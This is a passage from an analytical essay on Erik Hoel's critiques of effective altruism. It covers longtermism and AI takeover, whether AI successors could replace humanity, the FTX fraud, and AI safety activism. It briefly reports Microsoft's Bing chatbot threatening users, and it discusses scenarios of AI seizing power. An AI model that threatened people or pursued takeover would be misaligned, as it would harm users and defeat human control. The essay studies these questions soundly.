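The passage looks less callous in context. The economist Robin Hanson explains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that besides the importance of the future, the book's main concern is that the values controlling society might one day stop changing. MacAskill fears that immortal AI systems could keep one ideology in power for as long as civilisation lasts, and he wants humanity to spend centuries on moral reflection before doing anything irreversible. There he sorts dangers by their effect on the very long run, which separates a pandemic that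 might leave no civilisation from a takeover that would change what civilisation values.

The passage contains no claim that killing eight billion people would be acceptable. Near the end of the review, Hoel puts quotation marks around the view that the genocide would be bad "only if the wrong values got locked-in", but the wording is his own. By contrast, MacAskill wrote in a comment on Alexander's EA Forum post *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022) that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years".

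Hoel is right about total utilitarianism, however. If eight trillion AIs with good lives replaced eight billion humans with equally good lives, total wellbeing would be a thousand times higher, and a total utilitarian would have to call the result better. Someone who believes in rights can leave open how good the AI civilisation would be and still say that nobody may kill us to create it. MacAskill's question is reasonable for anyone who cares about the far future, but it becomes repugnant when a favourable answer could justify the killing.

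MacAskill has since extended his point to other kinds of extinction in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, the research nonprofit where he now works. If humans died out but most mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. With even odds at both steps, the chance that nobody replaces us is one in four. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as us should therefore value preventing extinction about 75 percent less than if nobody could replace us. MacAskill says that to call an AI takeover bad in the long term, you must judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one, and he suspects that most of his readers think it would be.

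He concludes in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that reducing the chance of a takeover is "desirable in and of itself", but that developers should also try to give AI good values in case they fail to prevent one. An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence, leave humans a self-governing society on Earth and use only the resources beyond the solar system. Under Hoel's axiom, this would presumably be better than extinction, because people on Earth could still read Shakespeare. The axiom gives him no obvious reason to care whether the AIs elsewhere flourish or suffer.

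### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) with this quarrel. He could accept some AI successors if they were conscious, distinct individuals who cared about things like art and philosophy, but he doubts that such AIs will appear by default. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it would have no use for music.

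Alexander then supposes that the successors have every quality he wants, and finds that he still resists. If an advanced alien fleet were coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, he expects that even Page would side with humanity. Alexander doesn't think this is bigotry, any more than it would have been racist for Native Americans to resist colonists who came to wipe them out. He reasons that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force.

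This is a better argument against a violent takeover than Hoel's, because it depends on neither utilitarianism nor any special value in being human, but it does not rule out gradual replacement. In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to real relationships. Alexander can regard something like that as "basically fine", but Hoel would call it a horror.

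Matthew Barnett takes the charge of prejudice further in his *Quick takes*. He expects that even unaligned AIs, which do not pursue the goals their designers intended, will probably be conscious and will have learned many of our moral concepts from human writing. He sees little reason to think them less deserving of life and liberty, and he would give them some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values.

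When a version of this objection came up in the comments on his 2021 essay, Hoel replied that artificial minds might be closer to insects than to mammals, and asked how much we would owe "a synthetic hive-mind that cares nothing for its members". He was also not sure that sentience is good in itself. His reply depends on what AIs turn out to be like, and Barnett's point about human writing is some evidence against it.

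In the inhuman-future essay, Hoel gives a more basic answer. He says we are right to feel more sympathy for beings whose way of living is closer to ours. His example is that a primate's suffering moves us more than an octopus's. But people have often felt less sympathy for foreigners too, and he does not explain why we should favour humanity but not our own nation. He can say that an axiom needs no further justification. Even so, you can favour your own children without denying that other children matter, and loyalty to humanity could work in the same way.

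Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid the problem in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think someone who values many kinds of mind should still refuse to hand the future to one that would leave no room for the others. The argument relies on their prediction that most possible minds would not value variety, but it doesn't assume that humans matter more than other minds.

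### Counting only the living

*What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, the Slow Boring piece by Yglesias that Hoel cited, argues that the name confuses people. Those who worry about AI mostly claim that it may well cause human extinction within 20 to 40 years. This factual claim is disputed, but if true it matters to anyone, including someone who cares only about her own family. Yglesias compares the situation to discovering, during a bed-net program, a new malaria parasite that is likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. You would need to persuade people that the parasite was real, but you could leave out the philosophy that led you to malaria work.

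A 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people now living would amount to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. In his post on longtermism, Alexander similarly valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse at 7,000 lives. He estimated that charities of the kind GiveWell recommends would need $30 million to save that many people, or about $4,300 a life. The table applies that price to eight billion people.

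| Reduction in the chance that everyone dies | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many at $4,300 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $344 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | $34 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $34 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $3.4 million |

A 1 percent risk is therefore enough to make AI safety important, but a donor also needs to know how much the money reduces that risk. If $30 million lowers it by one in a million, the project is about as good as the best global health charities. If the same sum lowers it by one in ten million, those charities save nearly nine times as many lives. Alexander thought that $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, but admitted that nobody can reliably calculate numbers that low.

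The forecaster Eli Lifland argued that making existential risk a priority does require counting future people. Yglesias answered that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". As a columnist, he could do very little about AI. He did almost all of it and still gave 10 percent of his subscription revenue to global health. His answer works for a journalist with few ways to help, but a foundation that can fund either cause has to choose between them.

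Counting future generations makes a large difference in one of Yglesias's examples. Suppose that killing half of humanity would cut the risk of extinction from climate change from 0.001 percent to 0.0001 percent. If we count only people alive today, this would prevent about 72,000 expected deaths but kill four billion people. It would save as many expected lives as it took only if extinction would also prevent about 440 trillion future lives, a number that some longtermists would accept. Yglesias thinks most people would find the trade odd, and people can worry about AI without such reasoning.

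But a calculation that counts only people alive today can also favour building AI faster. Barnett (2026) supports acceleration in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* because he expects it to bring billions of living people better medicine and greater prosperity. About 60 million people die each year, so the 80 million expected deaths from a 1 percent risk equal sixteen months of ordinary mortality. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those ordinary deaths, a two-year delay to remove the risk would lead to more deaths than it prevented. MacAskill had warned in his reply to Alexander that people who heard about AI without longtermism might decide that the benefits to themselves were worth the risk.

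One of Hoel's readers had suggested pausing AI for a few centuries, since humanity could still enjoy its benefits afterwards. But nobody now alive would enjoy them. A person can fear AI without being a longtermist, but accepting such a long pause requires some concern for people who do not exist yet. Hoel can justify that concern without adding up well-being, because his loyalty is to humanity across time. He writes of a thread between us and the people of Pompeii "that must not be severed".

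The 80 million figure still comes from aggregation. It avoids Hoel's complaint about hiccups, since it adds deaths only to other deaths, but it treats a 1 percent chance of losing everyone as equivalent to 80 million certain deaths. Loyalty to humanity requires no such conversion, so a donor cannot use it to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how much on malaria. If keeping humanity human outranks everything else, the smallest reduction in AI risk is worth more than any number of mosquito nets, which is the recklessness that Beckstead and Thomas describe. Otherwise, Hoel has to weigh it against the children who will die of malaria, and his axiom provides no way to do that. A ban mostly avoids this difficulty, because it restricts what companies may build.

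## After FTX: Hoel on effective altruism and the AI safety movement

Three months after *Why I am not an effective altruist* appeared, effective altruism lost Sam Bankman-Fried, whom Hoel calls its biggest funder, and a promised $24 billion. Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk published a leaked balance sheet showing that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token FTX had issued. Over the following week, customers rushed to withdraw their money, lenders began recalling their loans, and FTX went bankrupt (Weiss 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*).

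### Frankenstein's monster

Hoel responded that month with *FTX*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that compared Bankman-Fried to Frankenstein's monster and EA to the monster's maker. He accepted that almost nobody in the movement outside FTX knew what risks the company was taking, but he thought the collapse followed from the movement's moral philosophy. Bankman-Fried had set out to make a fortune to give away. One of his closest colleagues, Nishad Singh, said FTX could not have taken off without EA, which supplied its first employees and funding. Hoel thought Bankman-Fried held ordinary EA beliefs and was unusual only in how literally he acted on them.

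Hoel's best evidence concerns risk. Most people would get much less from a second $10 billion than from the first, so they would be mad to stake a fortune on an even chance of doubling it. A donor has less reason for caution, because there are nearly always more people to help. Hoel quotes Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours making this point to Bankman-Fried, who agreed completely. Wiblin thought altruists should be "much more open to making radical gambles like that". But Wiblin was talking about a donor who bets his own money, and Hoel quotes no EA leader who recommends betting customers' deposits. He asks instead whether a rule against this is really foundational to the movement.

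Hoel also said more about his own FTX grant. About eight months earlier, he had sent the FTX Future Fund a brief application, and it gave him $6,500 to help fund his newsletter. He announced the grant on Twitter, but the fund apparently never did, and he could not find it on the fund's website. He took this as a sign that FTX money was hard to trace, though one missing entry could also be a clerical lapse. He thought that recipients should return the money to the people FTX had robbed if they could.

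Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that people should follow the rules in most normal situations, and that this was "just rule utilitarianism", a familiar idea since John Stuart Mill. Hoel replied that Bankman-Fried knew about rule utilitarianism and had rejected it in writing. In 2012, Bankman-Fried called himself an act utilitarian and a "Benthamite", after Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. He also repeated a standard argument that rule utilitarianism collapses into act utilitarianism. Suppose a rule forbids exchanges from using deposits, but breaking it would do more good in one case. A rule with an exception for that case would have better consequences, so a rule utilitarian should prefer it. After enough exceptions, the rule permits whatever an act utilitarian would do.

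This argument assumes that people can recognise the exceptions. If executives may use deposits whenever they feel sure of repaying them, many will feel sure and be wrong, so a flat prohibition works better. So Alexander is right that a sensible rule utilitarian would have condemned the fraud. But Bankman-Fried knew the rule when he broke it, and a clever person who values rules only for their consequences can always suspect he has found an exception.

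Other people suspected that Bankman-Fried had never believed any of it. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper published messages in which she reminded him of a conversation that summer, when he had said that people should not do unethical things for the greater good. She asked whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front, and he answered "yeah", adding that not all of it was, but a lot was. *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a post on the EA Forum, described his moral views as somewhat incoherent at best. Hoel thought they were coherent. On his reading, Bankman-Fried was a sincere utilitarian whose respect for rules was the front.

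### What the trial added

Hoel wrote before the facts were clear. He wrongly described FTX as a fractional reserve, like an ordinary bank, and was unsure how much of its conduct was illegal. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*, he told customers that FTX kept their deposits safe and separate, while he had colleagues alter its code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts. He spent the money on investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. The sentencing judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

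Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments were sound and that everyone would have got their money back in time. The appeals court rejected this defence in June 2026. *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money". According to DW's *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years over FTX fraud*, the sentencing judge had made the same point by saying that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins does not earn a shorter sentence by paying it back.

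Hoel had speculated that in many possible worlds FTX survives and Bankman-Fried gives away a trillion dollars, so the gamble might have looked good in expectation. The fraud would still be wrong in those worlds under the courts' reasoning, much as Hoel condemns a surgeon who is never caught.

In the essay, Hoel conceded that obviously criminal or selfish acts would support the theory that EA was a front, so by his own test the trial strengthened the theory he rejected. But the testimony of Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, closely fits Hoel's reading of the messages. Weiss reports that she said Bankman-Fried thought only maximising utility mattered morally, and that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit that framework. Ellison had taken part in the fraud and had a motive to blame his influence, but Bankman-Fried's blog posts from 2012 support her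 account. The judge described him similarly, saying that he had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

Bankman-Fried could have sincerely believed in utilitarianism and also enjoyed spending other people's money. The evidence supports Hoel's account of him better than Hoel's account of the movement. Ellison's testimony, as Weiss presents it, sets Bankman-Fried apart from other utilitarians, who make room for rules against lying and stealing. Before FTX collapsed, MacAskill had written that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome. Many effective altruists shared Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk, but Hoel gives little evidence that they shared his attitude to lying and stealing.

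### Ten rounds of double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen had tested Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk in January 2022, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler (2022). Cowen proposed a game with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, 2 percent more than not playing. Every later round adds another 2 percent, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop.

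| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does (start = 1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.24 |

After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22 percent, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840. Professional gamblers avoid this problem by staking a small part of their money at a time. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible over many bets, recommends staking 2 percent per round at these odds. Even ten straight losses would then leave 82 percent of the money. Cowen's game doesn't allow small bets, because every round stakes the whole Earth.

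Bankman-Fried began with the caveats that the second Earth had to be somewhere humanity could not have settled anyway, and that in practice nobody could be sure of the odds. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He never quite said that he would play, but he felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be neutral about risks to social welfare.

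Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had told her he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made it twice as good. Michigan Public (2023) reports her saying that he took the same approach to risk in his businesses. In 2021, for example, he wanted Alameda to put $3 billion into speculative startup investments.

### Altman's bet

In a February 2023 footnote to *I am Bing, and I am evil*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel compared Bankman-Fried to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had once said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Hoel guessed that Altman expects benefits so large that building advanced AI seems right in terms of expected value. He called this "exactly the same thing" that Bankman-Fried did with FTX, except that when Altman gets it wrong, everyone dies.

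The comparison is strongest on consent, because most people have not agreed to Altman's gamble, just as FTX's customers did not agree to Bankman-Fried's. The risk also accumulates similarly. If each new generation of AI carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten of them.

The two cases differ in other respects. Bankman-Fried explained his reasoning at length, while Hoel infers Altman's from one remark. Altman also spoke of the danger in public, whereas Bankman-Fried hid the gamble from the people whose money he used. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe, and a company that refuses to take the risk may not make anyone safer if its rivals carry on.

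Expected value does not clearly favour building AI quickly, either. If building it carried a 10 percent chance of losing everything, success would have to make the future more than 11 percent better than it would otherwise be to justify the risk. A longtermist who thinks that waiting a few decades would remove most of the risk should wait. For this reason, many effective altruists oppose racing to build AI, so the expected-value reasoning that Hoel blames for FTX can also support the caution he wants.

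### Panic, lobbying and outrage

Hoel wrote the February essay because Microsoft had just released a Bing search chatbot that called itself Sydney and threatened some users. He thought the AI safety movement had responded badly to such companies. Many of its members hoped for a technical method that would align AI perfectly with human values. Hoel compared this to hoping that a genie will always grant exactly the wish you meant. The movement had also asked companies "very politely" to make sure humans survive, which he thought was as effective as politely asking Exxon to stop drilling for oil.

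He recommended activism instead. He argued that someone who understood the danger of climate change in 1970 did not need a foolproof plan, because political pressure had to come first and the plans could follow. He signed a petition to unplug Bing, and urged readers to throw soup on OpenAI's office doors and glue themselves to the floor. In a footnote he added that violence is immoral and always backfires. He still thought pressure could work because so few companies could build the most advanced systems.

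The next week, Hoel's *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person* gave the campaign more definite aims. He wanted regulators and the public to make the large companies slow their research, and he wanted laws that made companies liable for what their AIs produce. Since language models often make things up, liability would make them much less profitable. Justice Neil Gorsuch had recently suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that Section 230, which shields American websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover text written by AI. Hoel proposed that wealthy donors fund a lawsuit to settle the question. He also thought activism had already worked, because OpenAI published a statement after the Bing episode. The timing is weak evidence for this, and Hoel admits that the statement did not address the controversy.

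He was harshest about alignment research, which he said had amounted to "essentially nothing" because companies did not use it in any consequential way. This was wrong even then, because alignment researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Hoel himself mentions "the careful crafting of human feedback" in the same essay, as something only the big companies could do well. But RLHF also partly supports his argument about strategy, because it made language models more useful and easier to sell, which probably encouraged the race he wanted to slow.

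By 2026 some of the people calling for a slowdown worked at AI companies. In July more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher quit over safety fears, and dozens of politicians called for new rules, as Thompson (2026) recounts in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but his proposals include outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

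Campaigners wanted faster and firmer action. Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In November his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, attacked Amodei's company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). This is closer to the confrontation Hoel recommended in 2023. The employees' letter is some evidence for the gentler approach he dismissed, since it came from people inside the industry who could see the work for themselves.

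### What Hoel has said since

Hoel had already changed his mind about AI once. In 2017 he argued against superintelligence by analogy with the no free lunch theorem, which implies that a system that gets better at some tasks must get worse at others. In the second Bing essay he said he had been wrong, because training on text prediction had produced systems that could do many things.

His view of machine consciousness has since become firmer. In the first Bing essay, he treated the possibility that Sydney was conscious as a useful source of outrage, asking whether readers would tolerate even a 1 percent chance that Microsoft was killing a sentient being each time a chat window closed. In the second, he wrote that language models were "probably not conscious" but that he could not rule it out. *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious* (September 24, 2025) opposed giving AIs "exit rights" to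 conversations. *Don't dethrone consciousness!* (June 5, 2026) stated flatly that language models are not conscious and that believing otherwise is "culturally dangerous". An activist who followed his 2023 advice and campaigned on Sydney's possible suffering would now be spreading a belief he considers harmful.

Hoel still worries about what AI might do, which is consistent with his 2023 argument that an AI can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (September 15, 2026), he called for a ban on "smart machines making smarter machines". In the Bing essays, he considered a runaway cycle of self-improvement conceivable but thought people could worry about AI without believing in it. The ban he now proposes targets that cycle and sounds narrower than the ban on all strong AI that he wanted in 2021.

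### Has effective altruism recovered?

Hoel ended his FTX essay by predicting that EA "never recovers". He hoped and expected that many of its charities would still be active in ten years. But he thought the movement would lose its intellectual and cultural momentum and dilute into a set of successful institutions, some of which would barely mention their origins. He had recommended dilution in August as a remedy for the philosophy's problems, and by November he expected the scandal to cause it.

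The movement's reputation did suffer. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days. In an article excerpted on the LessWrong page *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the "specter of effective altruism" had loomed over the company's politics, particularly after Bankman-Fried's conviction. Some of the suspicion fell on board member Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that distributes much of Dustin Moskovitz's money. The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, though its old name had not mentioned effective altruism.

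Alexander replied to the movement's critics that same month in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023). He complained that people now associated the movement only with FTX and the OpenAI dispute, and he credited it with saving about 200,000 lives and helping to develop RLHF. Hoel could accept all of this, since he never doubted that the charities did good.

The number of people joining is better evidence against Hoel. Giving What We Can's pledges rose from just over 7,000 in 2022 to about 10,000 by 2025, so thousands of people signed up after the scandal. This growth does not prove that the movement has regained its cultural influence, and Hoel's ten-year period does not end until 2032. Meanwhile, concern about AI has spread well beyond the movement. Heads of state called for control of frontier AI models in the joint statement Brakel was responding to.
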